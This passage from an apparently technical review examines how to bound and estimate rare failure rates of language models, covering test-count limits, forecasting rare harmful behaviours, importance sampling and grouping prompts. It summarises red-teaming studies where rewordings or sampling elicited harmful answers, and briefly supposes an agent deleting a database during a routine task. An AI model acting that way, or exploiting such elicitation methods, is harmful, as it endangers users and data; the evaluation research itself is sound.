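| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

The first row is Zhao's hypothetical limit for the billing assistant, and a small company could manage the 119 conversations it requires. The last row would take three days of the service's entire traffic, and somebody would have to judge every answer. At one answer a minute, a person would need 5,000 hours for 300,000 answers and about 5,700 years for 3 billion.

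These numbers are minimums. If the system fails one test, the same claim needs over 50% more tests. Estimating a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 10 million tests to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate.

A long run of passes also gives limited assurance that an equally long or longer run will follow. Suppose the assessor starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. After $n$ passes, the chance that the next $m$ tasks all succeed is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 300,000 passes, the system has a 50% chance of completing another 300,000 tasks without a failure, and a 0.03% chance of completing a billion. A more optimistic prior would improve the forecast, but the assessor would have to justify it with something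 other than these tests.

### The limit for life-critical software

For life-critical systems, engineers have traditionally required a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ for a one-hour mission, the formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

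Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software often lay near or beyond the state of the art. The difficulty was more often in demonstrating such dependability than in achieving it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

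Testing the parts separately and multiplying the results doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one in a million, apparently from a few thousand tests of each part. But the filter's miss rate has to hold for the dangerous answers that this model actually gives, which may be the hardest ones to recognise. Collecting 3,000 of those takes about 3 million requests, as many as testing the whole system directly. Dangerous answers that people write for the test are easier to collect, but the assessor would have to show that they resemble the real ones.

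Dividing the inputs into cells or task groups doesn't reduce the total by itself either. Suppose the assessor divides $n$ tests among groups in proportion to their shares of use, $w_g$, and the system passes them all. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the chance of this result is

$$\prod_g(1-\lambda_g)^{n w_g}\;\le\;(1-\lambda)^n,\qquad \lambda=\sum_g w_g\lambda_g .$$

The two sides are equal when every group has the same failure rate. An assessor who doesn't know the rates has to allow for that case, so they need as many tests as they would without groups. With 3,000 tests spread over 100 equally common groups, each group gets 30 tests, which on their own show only that its failure rate is below about 9.5%.

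Grouping inputs can still narrow the interval when the system does fail and some groups clearly fail more often than others. It would save far more tests if all the inputs in a group failed or succeeded together, because one test would then show the result for every input in it.

### What prior evidence can add

The formula uses only the test results, but engineers usually also know how the developers built and checked the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that nobody can be certain of a reliability claim. Expert judgement will therefore keep a role, and the paper argues for treating the expert's confidence formally.

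A conservative Bayesian calculation takes what the expert states and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The remaining 1% is doubt, and if the expert's doubt is justified, the system might fail every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1%.

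Tests remove most of that doubt quickly, because a system that fails often would not pass them. After 3,000 passes, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails roughly once in 3,000 demands. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about 1.1 in 100,000, whereas the tests alone would have supported a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

This answers the sceptics, but it depends on the expert. Passing more tests can never bring the worst-case failure probability below the expert's own figure, so a claim of one in a billion needs an expert who already has good reason to believe it. For a short program, that reason might be a proof of its logic or the record of similar programs, but it is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence in a language model's answers to open-ended requests.

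Some claims about the surrounding service are easier to justify. The billing assistant cannot change an account, whatever its model writes, so its design rules out one kind of failure without testing the model. Zhao accepts evidence from design, containment and monitoring alongside test results, provided the assessor states what each contributes and its limits.

### People who look for failures

Someone who wants the model to fail chooses a request that is likely to make it fail, and tries another if the company blocks it, so their requests don't follow the operational profile. Suppose ordinary users send a certain failing prompt once in a billion requests, which gives it negligible weight in the reliability calculation. If somebody publishes the prompt and people start sending it once in 10,000 requests, its weight rises 100,000-fold even though the model hasn't changed.

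Finding such a prompt may take little skill. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models without any tricks to evade their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

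Some of that increase may come from the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of questions even if every answer were harmless. A failure rate below the judge's error rate is hard to measure, however many tests the assessor runs.

Wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each question. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is far too small to check by plain sampling, but other questions also showed differences of several orders of magnitude. An attacker can try all 25 wordings and use the one that works best.

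Zhao replies that reliability claims and security claims should be kept separate. A reliability claim covers a stated population of users, while a security claim needs adversarial testing and reasoning about the worst case or the attacker's strategy. This division is sound, but it narrows what the reliability figure means. A company that reports one failure in 1,000 has to add that the figure excludes people trying to cause failures, and for a public chatbot those people may cause much of the harm.

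### Rare failures that do the most harm

An average failure probability counts every failure equally, so a thousand misplaced commas count for more than one piece of fatal medical advice. Assessors can grade failures by severity and make a separate claim about the serious ones, as Zhao does for the billing assistant. But serious failures are usually rarer, so supporting that claim takes more tests.

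Suppose one request in a million describes a medical emergency, and the model mishandles half of them. These failures add only one in 2 million to the overall failure rate, and 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of including an emergency request. An assessor who knows about the problem can test emergencies separately. About 3,000 passes on a fair sample of emergency requests would bring the upper limit on that group's failure rate down to 1 in 1,000, and the limit on its contribution to the overall rate down to one in a billion.

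This works because the assessor can pick out the dangerous requests in advance. It doesn't help with harm that nobody foresaw, or with harm that could follow from any request, such as an agent deleting a database during a routine task.

### Forecasting from the upper tail

The tests a company can run provide more information than a count of failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request a hundred times may still have a small chance of complying, and that chance differs between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a small sample, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample.

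The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log(-\log p_n)=\alpha+\beta\log n ,$$

and fit the line to the ten highest values. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p_n$ is $10^{-6}$ for one request in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more steps shrink it to 2.67 and then to 1.78. Among 100,000 requests, the assessor should therefore expect one that succeeds about once in 60 tries, even if all 1,000 test requests failed to produce the behaviour.

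Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

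The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a keyword for the substance, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

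The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, but a company that runs 1,000 tests and then serves a billion requests needs them to cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but could not check because generating so many requests would cost too much. Forecasting eases the problem of scale but doesn't address attackers, because Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

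Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from better estimates of each request's risk, and the forecasts matched the results on held-back requests. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so almost every held-back request was a rewording of a question already in the evaluation set, whereas new users would ask new questions.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

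When an output never appears in a sample, a model's internal calculations might reveal more about its probability than the sample does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, illustrate this with a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the program's input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of the code's probability.

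Wu and Hilton tested four methods on language models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random strings of tokens from eight distributions. To establish the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

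One method splits the model's final activations, the numbers from which it calculates its output, into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This worked better than plain sampling. Searching for inputs that trigger the token worked better still, but it can fail when such inputs are hard to find.

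By late 2026, researchers had extended this work in several directions:

- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting, which the cell-based method uses for rare errors, to the activations of the same small models. Their estimates were usually less biased than those of the recombination method. The older method tends to overestimate the rarest events, so it can still be preferable when an underestimate would be costly.
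- Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, dispensed with samples and calculated how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. With as much computation as about 5,700 samples, their error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. The networks were simple ones with random weights, and extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem.
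- Angell and colleagues shifted a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the shift. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, so that 500 samples could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the weights of a copy of the model for the same purpose. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

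The last two methods estimate only the final factor in Zhao's formula, the chance of failure on one fixed prompt. Like bound propagation, they need access to the model's weights.

Accuracy is limited too. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, Yang and colleagues found that 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were off by at most about 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16. That is impressive for such rare events, but an event estimated at one in a billion could have a true probability of one in 60 million. Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certificates, partly because the activations their search finds may not correspond to any possible text.

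### Claims that both sides can accept

The two sides disagree less than their general statements suggest. The sceptical argument does not rule out modest claims, and Zhao would have an assessor report that a claim is unsupported when there is not enough evidence for it. The table applies both positions to a fixed version of a service.

| Claim | What would support it | Can both sides accept it? |
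|---|---|---|
| Stated users meet a failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | About 3,000 passes on a fair sample of use | Yes, if the judge is accurate enough |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 passes, or fewer with strong prior evidence | Only with a judge whose errors are rarer still |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion | About 3 billion passes, or prior evidence that is already that strong | No, for an open-ended model |
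| The service cannot take a certain action | A design that withholds the necessary permission | Yes, if the restriction itself is secure |
| Attackers cannot obtain a certain kind of answer | A separate security argument | Not on the basis of a usage-weighted average |

The main dispute concerns failure probabilities between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, where plain testing takes too many tests to be practical but other methods offer some help. Each of those methods adds an assumption that the available tests can't fully check. For example, a forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, and a conservative Bayesian claim assumes that the expert's confidence is justified. An assessor who reports a figure in this range should state the assumption beside it and show how much the figure changes if the assumption is wrong.

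## Can prompts and images be grouped so that members of a group fail alike?

Grouping would save the most tests if the members of each group failed or succeeded together. The cell-based method looked for such groups among neighbouring images. Prompts for language models have to be grouped some other way, and researchers have tried subject labels, similarity of meaning, fill-in-the-blank templates and ratings of difficulty.

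### Neighbouring prompts can need opposite answers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and many real prompts are much longer. Most of these strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test individually.

The number of possible prompts doesn't by itself rule out cells. There are even more possible small photographs, with about $10^{925}$ cells for CIFAR-10 at the coarsest division. But a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a slight change to its pixels, so an assessor can give every image in a neighbourhood the same label.

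In text, nearly identical inputs can have different correct answers. Adding "not" to "Which of these invoices are overdue?" reverses the correct answer, and changing one digit in a sum changes the total. If distance means the number of tokens that differ, the closest prompts with different answers are one token apart. Text is then r-separated, but this doesn't help to group prompts, because a cell small enough to guarantee that all its prompts share a correct answer holds only one prompt.

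A model may fail more often on one prompt than on another with the same answer. "What is 6 × 7?" and "What is 1,806 ÷ 43?" both have the answer 42, but a weak model may get only the easier one right. The assessor can use r-separation to determine which answer to test against, but it is a further assumption, even for images, that a model fails equally often on inputs with the same answer.

For models that take images as well as text, the distance between images that need different answers depends on what the user asks. Photographs of different objects usually differ in many pixels. But if the user asks for the reading on an electricity meter, a photograph showing 3,581 and one showing 3,531 may differ only in a small patch. Robustness researchers usually measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel. The two photographs are far apart by that measure, because some pixels go from dark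 to light, but almost identical by the average change. A hairline fracture may change an X-ray only slightly by either measure.

The same image can need different answers, because one user may ask whether the left valve is open and another may ask about the right one. Grouping image-question pairs therefore has the same problem as grouping text. There seem to be no published measurements of $r$ for open questions about images.

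### Any groups give the right average, but few make it more precise

As with task groups, the weighted sum $\lambda=\sum_g w_g\lambda_g$ is correct for any grouping, even prompts sorted by their first letter, as long as the assessor samples the members of each group in proportion to how often people use them. Grouping members that fail alike makes the estimate more precise and allows tests on some members to support a claim about others.

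The gain in precision follows from splitting the variance of a single pass-or-fail result:

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)=\sum_g w_g\,\lambda_g(1-\lambda_g)+\sum_g w_g(\lambda_g-\lambda)^2 .$$

The left side is the variance when the assessor draws tests at random from all use. The right side contains the variance within groups and the variance between them. Spreading the tests over the groups in proportion to each group's share of use removes only the variance between groups.

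Suppose two groups of tasks come up equally often in use, and the model fails on 1% of tasks in one and 19% in the other. The overall failure rate is 10%, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance inside the groups is the average of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.19 × 0.81, which is 0.0819. Sampling by group therefore lowers the variance of the estimate by only 9%, although the model fails 19 times as often in one group as in the other. The assessor could get the same precision with 910 tests instead of 1,000.

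The same 9% measures how alike the members are, because it is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same randomly chosen group. If one task fails, the chance that another from its group also fails rises from 10% to 18%. If it passes, the chance falls only to 9.1%, so one passed test provides very little evidence about the other members.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that if every group is equally accurate, sampling in proportion to size is no better than plain random sampling. An assessor who roughly knows the failure rates can do better by testing the groups with more variable results more heavily, which is called Neyman allocation. In the example, giving about four fifths of the tests to the worse group and correcting for the imbalance afterwards lowers the variance by 33%.

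Much larger savings require groups in which almost all members fail or almost all succeed. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) grouped images by the predicted chance that a model would classify them correctly. The model had not been trained on the image collections used. The grouping cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 but saved none on a collection of video-game frames.

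With proportional sampling, the groups would have to account for 90% of the variance to reduce the required sample size tenfold. That is plausible when the predictions come from a second classifier that is nearly always right, which is one of the options Fogliato and colleagues describe. Someone assessing the strongest available language model has no better model to supply those predictions.

Grouping queries by topic can also help, at least for some measurements. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) compared several ways of grouping real search queries and found that grouping by topic reduced the variance most. But it measured the relevance of search results, so the finding may not apply to a model's mistakes.

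### Failures tied to a single number

Kim and colleagues tested very narrow groups. They turned nine school word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Every version of a template requires the same steps to solve. In one template, a fish has several smaller fish attached to it, and the task is to find their combined length as a percentage of the big fish's length.

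They tested three small models. A model's answer to each problem was the majority vote of up to 24 attempts, and a wrong vote or a tie counted as a failure. To save computation, they generated between 16 and 40 attempts per problem once and drew all later votes from this stored pool.

The failures did not spread evenly over the versions. In three cases, most of them involved one value of one blank:

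| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a given ratio | The water part of the ratio is 1 | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Coloured golf balls | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | Works out 2/7 of 84 as 12, not 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Areas of fruit | An area is 35 | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 wrongly |

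These are the most striking examples. To measure concentration more broadly, Kim and colleagues calculated what share of the failures would have to move to another value for the spread to be even. Across 17 pairs of model and template, the share for the most uneven blank in each pair ranged from 21% to 98%, with a median of 87%. Some of these shares may be too high, because a few dozen failures can't spread evenly over hundreds of values, even if they occur at random.

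The cell-based method relies on sampling evenly within a group, which this concentration of failures undermines. On the fish problem, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of versions. A tester who drew 1,000 versions at random would have a 78% chance of seeing no failures and therefore not learning where they occur. The template's average failure rate also describes few of its users well. For example, if 2/7 were one of 20 equally common fractions in the golf-ball problem, a teacher who always used 2/7 would see about 16 times the average failure rate.

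### How importance sampling uses the concentration

Kim and colleagues turned the same fact into a way of saving tests. Their method, importance sampling, oversamples failure-prone cases and weights the results to correct for this, as in the example of the muddled billing messages. Let $P(Z)$ be the probability of the version $Z$ in the population of interest, $Q(Z)$ its probability in the test, and $f(Z)$ equal to 1 if the model fails. The estimate from $N$ tests is

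$$\hat\mu_Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(Z_i)\,\frac{P(Z_i)}{Q(Z_i)},\qquad Z_i\sim Q .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one value appears in 2% of versions, and the model fails on 5% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.1% + 0.0196%, or 0.1196%, and versions with that value account for 84% of failures. Plain sampling would find about 12 failures in 10,000 tests.

If half of the 10,000 tests use the troublesome value, they produce about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, for a total of 10. The other half produce about one failure, with a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The sum is 11.96, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.1196% again. The variance is about 2.8 times lower than with plain sampling. Separating the two groups and testing them in proportion to their shares would have lowered it by only 4%.

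In this example, no split of the tests could reduce the variance more than about 3.6-fold, because the 16% of failures scattered outside the troublesome group are as hard to find as before.

Kim and colleagues do not know the troublesome values in advance, so they learn $Q$ by the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model and keep the versions on which it fails.
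3. Make the values that appear in those failures somewhat more likely, after correcting for how often the test drew them.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds, then mix the result with the original distribution.

The last step protects against overlooked failures. If a tenth of the draws still come from $P$, every version can still be drawn and no result can have a weight above 10.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem, and the next largest was about 17-fold. Across the 17 pairs, with the largest votes and a tenth of the draws from the original distribution, the median saving was about 4.6-fold, and one pair had no saving.

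The 156-fold saving also depends on voting. When 16 attempts vote on each answer, occasional errors are outvoted and only systematic failures remain. With four attempts per vote, the saving on the same problem was 1.06-fold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting. Chatbot users normally get a single answer, so the smaller savings are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

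The paper shows the "five nines" of its title, 99.999% reliability, only where a model never failed in a million draws. The upper limit on the failure rate in those cases is 0.00053%. That limit applies to about 100,000 versions of one problem and is weak evidence about school mathematics in general. The failure rates that could be estimated were higher, such as 0.0614% for Qwen on the fish problem and 2.59% for Gemini on another template.

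An assessor can still use the method to get a usage-weighted failure rate, by replacing the even distribution $P$ with the frequencies found in records of use. The assessor can also use the learned distribution $Q$ to find which values cause failures, put those cases into their own group, test it separately and report its failure rate to the people affected. For Zhao's billing assistant, the blanks might be the plan, the amount and the number of days since the customer cancelled.

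However, the search updates $Q$ only when a batch contains failures, so the first failure of a very reliable model may take tens of thousands of runs to find. Somebody also has to write the template, since people's requests seldom come with labelled blanks. The search cannot identify a value as a cause if nobody made it a blank.

### How much does rewording change the result?

Different wordings of the same demand are the most obvious group to expect to fail alike. How much the realisation distribution matters depends on whether they do.

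Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that reformatting a prompt could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, and some of the variation in such studies comes from how researchers score the answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each. Many earlier studies had scored answers by rigid rules, such as matching a fixed text pattern or comparing the model's probabilities for the listed options. With such scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model compared each answer with the correct one.

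Careful scoring rules worked as well as a judge. On competition mathematics, where software checked whether two expressions were equal, accuracy hardly changed with the prompt's wording under either kind of scoring. Much of the reported sensitivity to wording seems to have come from flawed scoring.

But a model with a steady average doesn't necessarily get the same questions right each time. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The share was 48% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The models picked their most likely token at every step, so random generation doesn't explain the changes, though occasional errors by the people checking might.

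Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has minimal impact, a fair conclusion when comparing models by their average scores. But 27% is a lot for an assessor who tests one wording and wants to make a claim about the others. Their wordings were also GPT-4o's paraphrases of the instructions, and users vary their messages in many other ways.

Some changes in wording cause failures that go together across many questions. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, analysed random changes that leave the meaning alone, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different layouts. Let $M_i(x)$ be one of the scores that a model computes for the input $x$, and let $\delta x$ be a random change. They show that the average shift,

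$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta x}\big[M_i(x+\delta x)-M_i(x)\big],$$

is often not zero. The changes then do more than add noise around the original score. They push it in a particular direction, and if the shift is large enough, the model's decision changes.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and a new layout lowers the score by about 0.3 for every question. Questions that scored between 0 and 0.3 all switch to "no" together. Asking more questions in the same layout would not average this out, so an assessor should treat each layout as its own group and sample several. The paper proposes subtracting a constant from the score, which can partly correct the shift. The changes improved accuracy in some of the tasks.

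The experiments can't show how common the problem is because they used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and included only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. Evidence on stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5's loss of accuracy in *Brittlebench*, suggests that the problem is now smaller but still exists.

### Which groupings predict failure on new tasks?

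A grouping is useful if an untested task can be assigned to a group and the group gives some indication of how likely the model is to fail. Lists of subjects and skills are the easiest groupings to obtain. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each tests and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. (They left out one further skill on which accuracy was zero.) Skill labels therefore identify some weak areas, but most errors lay outside them, especially for the stronger model.

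*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) is more pessimistic. It tested how well language models estimate the probability of one fact about a person or thing from the other facts in a dataset. Performance varied widely between tasks on the same dataset, and subject matter did not explain the differences. The paper therefore recommends validating a model separately for each prediction task.

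Clustering by similarity of meaning has mixed results. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the weak areas that labels had already revealed. One earlier method, which clusters embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster, did not find them reliably. Another embedding method did very well on the mathematics subjects of a general knowledge test but badly on the health subjects. Showing GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common often worked better than either method.

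In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered tasks from six benchmarks by which of 18 models failed on them. Clustering by the tasks' meaning alone left 45% of them unassigned. Using only the models' results left 20% unassigned, and adding a little information about meaning to the results reduced this to 3%. Most clusters made with the combined method contained tasks from more than one benchmark, such as knowledge questions together with programming problems.

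Saban could rank a new model's weak areas much better with 50 tasks spread over these clusters than with 50 random tasks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, against 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, the clusters (0.74) still did much better than random choice (0.54), but spreading the tasks over the benchmarks did slightly better (0.76).

There are two reasons to be cautious about the data. Over half of the entries for the hard tasks were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. Saban also reports that every leading model failed 836 of the 2,664 tasks, although such models usually do very well on most of these benchmarks. Many of those failures may be scoring errors like those Hua and colleagues describe.

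The larger limitation is that the method predicts how a new model will do on known tasks, while an assessor usually needs to predict how a known model will do on new ones. To group a new prompt by which models fail on it, the assessor would have to run it on many models and judge every answer, which takes more work than testing the known model directly.

Grouping failures by cause has a similar problem. *ProbeAgent* (2026) notes that different tasks can expose the same error and that similar bad outcomes can have different causes. It therefore uses a language model to compare explanations of failures in pairs, then groups the failures that seem to share a mechanism. These groups help with repairs, but they contain only failures, so they can't provide a failure rate. The assessor would also need to know how many successful tasks met the same conditions.

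### Ratings of difficulty

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on new tasks. Its method, ADeLe, rates what a question demands of anyone who answers it on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as the amount of work required. ADeLe also measures how hard the answer is to guess.

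GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those reached by five people (average rank correlation 0.86). A separate program then learned which ratings were associated with success for each of 15 language models.

The comparison used two other predictors. One used the average of the question's word vectors, a simple kind of embedding. The other was an 8-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained on the text of the questions. The table gives each predictor's chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

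| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of difficulty | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The ratings, the averaged word vectors and the trained language model all do well on familiar tasks, but they differ as tasks become less familiar. On new benchmarks the word vectors are no better than guessing, and for GPT-4o they score 0.398, which means they tend to rank failures above successes. Averaged word vectors are weak embeddings because they ignore word order and hardly change when somebody adds "not" to a long question. A modern embedding might do better, so the trained language model is a fairer comparison, though it still loses more accuracy than the ratings do on unfamiliar tasks.

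An assessor could use combinations of ratings in place of cells. Six levels on each of 18 scales would give $6^{18}$, or about $10^{14}$, combinations. But the six most informative scales predict nearly as well as all 18 and have only 46,656 combinations, fewer than the number of cells in the Siemens square. A simpler method would be to sort tasks into perhaps ten bands by their predicted chance of failure, as Fogliato and colleagues did with images, and then measure the actual failure rate in each band.

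Measuring the rates is still necessary because, on new benchmarks, the predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The predictions are accurate enough to help decide where to test more, but the error is far too large to support a claim that the failure probability is 1 in 1,000.

Difficulty ratings would also miss the kind of failure that Kim and colleagues found. Working out 2/7 of 84 and 3/7 of 84 would surely get the same ratings on every scale, yet a model might reliably fail at only one of them. Ratings can separate broad classes of easy and hard tasks, and testers can then search within templates for isolated faults in the classes that matter most.

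The work has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. This figure may be the ranking score for familiar tasks, which the 2025 version lists as 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models. Other researchers have begun to build on the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to predict the risk of a bad answer before the model writes one. No one seems to have independently checked the predictions on new benchmarks yet.

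The table compares the candidates by what an assessor would need in order to use them.

| Grouping | How a new task gets its group | Does it predict failure on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or skill | From a label | Somewhat, but most errors fall outside the weak groups |
| Similar meaning | From an embedding | Unreliably, and worst on unfamiliar benchmarks |
| Which models fail on it | By running many models | Tested for new models, not new tasks |
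| Values in a template | From the blanks | Very well in some templates, but only within each one |
| Difficulty ratings | From a language model's ratings | Best so far, but too coarse for rare failures |

### Agents and images

When a model acts as an agent, the checks on a single task form a natural group. *CLASHarness* (2026) scores each computer-use task with several checks and compares the results with those expected if the checks failed independently. Failures clustered for 12 of 15 models, which tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four, with fewer results in between. For leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, checks on the same task still tended to fail together after easy tasks were separated from hard ones.

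Like conversations about the same billing incident, checks that fail together provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding checks for estimating how often an agent fails.

There is little evidence on models that combine images and text. ADeLe covers only text, and Microsoft describes extending it to images as a possibility. The cell-based method compressed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images into a latent space, which groups pictures that look alike but doesn't account for what the user asks about them.

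An assessor might instead group requests by obvious features, such as the number of images. *AgentVista* (2026), which tested 14 models on realistic visual tasks that take many steps, found that tasks with several images were not uniformly harder than tasks with one. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed only 27% of the tasks, so there were enough failures for a strong effect to show. Model families also differed in which kinds of task they did best on. Groups based on one model's weaknesses may therefore stop working when the company replaces that model.

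## Can failure be judged when there is no fixed set of labels?

Somebody has to decide whether each answer failed, however the assessor groups the prompts. In the cell-based method, that decision takes almost no work, because the label of one image applies to its whole cell. Zhao and colleagues mention the oracle problem (the difficulty of knowing the right output) only for empty cells, which they label by majority vote.

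Free-form answers have no such label. If a customer asks the billing assistant about a late fee, many different replies would be acceptable. A reply might also be partly right, explaining the fee correctly but giving the wrong date for the next payment. A one-line reply might satisfy a customer who only wants the amount, but not one who wants to know how to avoid the fee next time. The assessor therefore needs an oracle that can judge answers nobody has seen before.

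### Tests, proofs and reference answers

If the answer is a program, the assessor can run it on test cases. This works even when many different programs would be acceptable, because they can all pass the same tests. But tests miss faults on inputs they leave out.

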